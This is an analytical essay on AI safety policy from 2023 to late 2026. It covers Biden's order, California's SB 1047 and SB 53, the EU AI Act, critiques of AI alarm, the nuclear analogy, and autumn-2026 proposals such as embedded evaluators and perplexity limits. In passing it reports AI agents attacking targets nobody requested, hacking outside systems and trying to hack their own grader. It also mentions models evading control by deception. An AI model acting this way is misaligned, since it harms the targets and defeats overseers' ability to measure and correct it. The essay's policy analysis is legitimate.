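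Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above the threshold, how they protected it from theft and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Securitization theorists might call that an exceptional power, but he used it only to require information. The order described the hazard fairly clearly, as models that could help people make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. But the public could not see the companies' reports, and President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

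California's SB 1047 went further. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

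Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But each company writes its own plan, so the state can punish a company that doesn't follow its plan, but not one whose plan is too weak.

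Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. An official code of practice narrows the vague term "systemic risk" to four dangers, including loss of control. The European Commission can change the computing threshold used to identify the most capable models without passing a new law. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

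| Measure | Clear hazard | Burdens fit the hazard | People can check and revise it | Outlasts the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Yes | Light, mostly reporting | Officials could, but the public could not | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, with outside audits | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 | Yes | Light, and only the largest companies carry most of it | Partly: plans are public and the state reviews its definitions yearly, but no audits | Too early to say, and Trump's order against state AI laws threatens it |
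| EU duties | Broad in the law, clearer in the code | Heavier, for a small number of companies | Yes for officials, less so for the public | Too early to say |

All of these measures use computation as a guide to ability, and it becomes a worse guide each year because developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same amount of computation.

### Whether the warnings mattered

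The best evidence that researchers' warnings influenced the laws is the laws' wording. Few politicians worried about a model deceiving its developer before researchers began to warn of it, yet Biden's order and SB 53 both mention this danger. The link is even more direct for SB 1047, which was co-sponsored by an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the group that published the extinction statement.

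Factors other than the warnings also shaped policy. After ChatGPT, every government had to have a view on AI. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. In Europe, legislators were working on rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared. France and Germany both had promising AI companies to protect, and in November 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit, they and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves.

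The two California bills are a more useful comparison, because the state, the sponsor, the governor and the feared catastrophe were all the same. Newsom rejected the bill that included audits and a duty to hold models back, then signed SB 53, which was based on disclosure. The warnings seem to have put catastrophe on the legislature's agenda, while the cost to industry limited what the law could require. Newsom may also have been more willing to sign SB 53 because the experts he had appointed recommended much of its content.

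### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments fear the wrong thing. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades, because businesses and public services are slow to adopt even very good inventions. They argue that people who instead imagine AI as a superintelligence will naturally want to let only a few trusted organizations control it, by licensing developers or banning the release of open models.

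Narayanan and Kapoor object that such restrictions are hard to enforce because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that restrictions concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems whose failures would affect everyone. Instead, they favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. A government worried about AI-designed viruses, for example, could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

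The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports part of this argument. Hugging Face ended up defending itself with an open Chinese model, so a policy that had kept capable models away from the public would have hurt the company.

The same attack is also evidence for the other side. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also reports that AI is now helping to build the next generation of AI faster. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would offer little protection if the dangerous steps happen inside a few laboratories that adopt their own inventions immediately.

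Fear of superintelligence has so far led to fewer restrictions than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest. SB 1047 came closest to what they oppose, and it failed. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and it includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they favor. Their criticism applies better to proposals that governments have not adopted, such as a ban on superintelligence.

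### Whether alarm serves AI companies

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Other critics suspect that large companies instead want strict rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. Both explanations could be true of different companies, but they predict different behavior.

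The record fits neither account well. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models, which looks like support for strict rules. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it gives those developers no obvious advantage over small competitors.

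Warnings about AI don't seem to deter investors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so this doesn't show that the warning was a sales technique.

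A better version of the criticism accepts that the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive proposed terms for slowing it down. A company in that position might sincerely prefer rules that preserve its lead. But others can use its warning for their own purposes. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded to Amodei's essay by demanding more than he had proposed, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

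### Whether extinction displaced present harms

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that catastrophe headlines make the public less worried about present harms. Legislators and charities could still be distracted from those harms, because they have limited time and money. The months after the extinction statement are a rough test of whether this happened.

Bletchley offers some support for the distraction hypothesis. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to human extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government explained that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to address present harms. Biden's order, from the same week, counts against the hypothesis because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League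 to fight biased software, called it "quite comprehensive".

Donors also kept funding organizations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year ($570,000 over five years, awarded in 2021) to about $443,000 a year ($1.33 million over three years, awarded in August 2023). The foundation also increased its yearly funding for DAIR, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a well-known critic of talk about extinction. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

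Google searches show a similar pattern. A statistical analysis of searches since January 2022 estimated how interest in extinction risk affected interest in 14 other subjects, people and organizations, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction risk appeared to increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, another prominent critic, and to reduce interest in "AI ethics" and copyright. Searches about AI ethics and copyright still increased over the whole period.

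This evidence is weak, because other events could have driven both kinds of search. It also ends in 2023, and foundations can take months to change their priorities. But the people who made the distraction argument rarely offered any data. Narayanan once made the argument himself but has since said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners against catastrophe and campaigners against present harms have often helped each other in policy, even though they generally don't want to work together.

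### How much evidence a grave risk needs

*Nature*'s editorial also called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. The philosopher Huw Price thinks this gets the burden of proof backwards. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it.

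Hospitals already work this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a patient overnight costs 1 unit, and that sending home someone who is having a heart attack causes a loss of 100 units, which the stay would prevent. The hospital should keep anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1% (1 ÷ 100). It will keep many healthy people, but the total loss will be smaller than if it missed the sick ones. If a missed heart attack caused a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.01%.

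Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. AI companies may have the same problem. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

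One objection is that this principle would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster, however improbable. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for now, but it makes the argument depend on those estimates. Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. This rate is hard to apply to AI because nobody has said what would count as one flight.

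Price's argument justifies discussing catastrophe and paying for research on it, but doesn't by itself justify expensive restrictions. In the hospital example, surgery that costs 30 units would make sense only above a 30% chance of a heart attack, even if it always worked. So the probability needed to justify a remedy depends on the remedy's cost as well as on the size of the danger. *Nature*'s editors could have agreed to discuss extinction on weak evidence and still asked for much stronger evidence before supporting a ban. Weak evidence can also justify discussing the dangers of a remedy, so someone who thinks that government control of AI could end in tyranny can ask others to take that possibility seriously without proof.

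### What the nuclear analogy offers

People who fear a catastrophe often compare AI to nuclear weapons, as the extinction statement did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. These works suggest several policies.

- **Control the ingredients.** Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, because only a few companies can make them.
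- **Inspect.** Many researchers propose an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.
- **Deter.** One proposal adapts the idea of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would be able to sabotage the others' AI projects, so none would dare to seek dominance.
- **Make developers prove safety.** Nuclear operators have to show regulators that their risks are below a set level, and AI developers could do the same.

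In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A plan for AI that freezes one country's advantage would probably meet the same response. Soviet spies also learned the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that a leading AI project can't count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety research, because competitors would be close behind.

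Comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads people if they expect AI to be as easy to control as plutonium. Chips don't give off radiation that inspectors can detect, and a trained model can spread across the internet. Private companies, rather than governments, lead AI development, and the same model may be used to write a poem or attack a power grid. After Hiroshima, governments agreed that atomic weapons were dangerous, but no AI disaster has led them all to agree about the danger of AI. For reasons like these, most research on an "IAEA for AI" also stresses the idea's limits.

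Hatz argues that the analogy is still valuable because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows what won't work and makes ambitious ideas respectable. The last of these could be a drawback, since a comparison can make an international monopoly on AI chips seem reasonable without any evidence that it would work. Hatz's defense is also hard to refute, because she counts both the similarities and the differences as instructive, and by that standard a comparison with almost any technology would be useful.

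Existing measures mostly borrow from the regulation of more ordinary industries. The EU's AI Act draws on product safety law, and Amodei used bank supervision as the model for his plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. These precedents are less dramatic than nuclear arms control, but unlike it, they offer decades of practice in inspecting private companies.

### The warnings of September 2026

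Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 drew more attention than any earlier warning from inside an AI company. By early October, according to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and had called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

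Amodei published his call to slow AI development within days of Coxon's post, but the post may not have prompted it. His three-step plan probably took longer than that to prepare, and he gave two other reasons for it: the pace at which AI was improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models available then were too weak to help researchers learn much about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, the open letter asking for a six-month halt proposed a reasonable remedy too early.

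The first step in Amodei's plan was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, regardless of what its competitors did. In October it announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. It can't take the other two steps alone, because they require coordination among companies in democracies and then among all governments.

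On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord is surprising from a president who had revoked Biden's order and dismissed attempts to control AI. The recent safety failures probably did more to produce it than warnings about extinction.

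In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should do more, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The rival-state frame therefore limits the remedies that even an executive worried about AI will consider.

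### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in AI capability.

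A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Suppose a model reads three words in turn, and just before each one it had given the correct word a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability):

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

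A language model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that perplexity is a better basis for limits than computation alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently. Using perplexity would fix this weakness in the thresholds in American and European law.

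Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, without affecting the measured loss. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit in the first stage and keep making its model more capable in the second.

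This exchange is a good example of alarm leading to careful reasoning. Two competitors went beyond earlier statements that a danger existed by sharing commercially sensitive data and arguing about how to measure that danger. They have not yet agreed on a limit. Even with a perfect measure of ability, they would still need to tell whether a company understands its models well enough to continue, and that understanding is probably harder to measure than perplexity.

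Anthropic had already tried a different approach in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures show more directly whether humans are losing control of AI development, but publishing them doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping them at any particular level.

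### Andy Burnham's call for human control

In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on advanced AI. He spoke hours after Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

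Burnham became more urgent after the AI Security Institute wrote to him on 29 November. The institute warned that no known method can guarantee that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

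*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four parts for the proposed compact. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The parts on openness and independent checks could become precise rules, but the part on noticing and correcting failures is more of a hope if the institute is right that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend.

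Burnham's domestic plans are more definite. A cybersecurity bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the latest budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defenses and protecting public services. The government linked these plans to a recent attack on its welfare department, which it suspects involved AI tools. It seems to have found it easier to write specific rules in response to an attack that had already happened than in response to the prospect of self-improving AI.

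### Which promises outsiders can check

| Step in autumn 2026 | What it commits anyone to do | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing | – |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Give METR staff access like that of employees | Yes, through their reports, though Anthropic can redact details |
| White House accord | Accept controls, audits and board oversight | Only in part, since one page leaves most details to the companies |
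| Anthropic's three measures | No limit on any of them | Partly, once outside evaluators verify the figures |
| Amodei's five principles | Nothing until a legislature acts | Not yet |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing until companies adopt a limit | Perplexity could be checked, but readiness to go further is harder to judge |
| Burnham's call | Publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami | Yes for the deadline, not yet for the four guardrails |

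Anthropic's arrangement with its evaluators is the clearest case of a warning that led to something outsiders can verify, but it is voluntary, and no law prevents the company from ending it. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. For now, a company that breaks its commitments on catastrophic risk faces greater legal risk from SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which legislators passed before the warnings of 2026, than from anything it signed that autumn.
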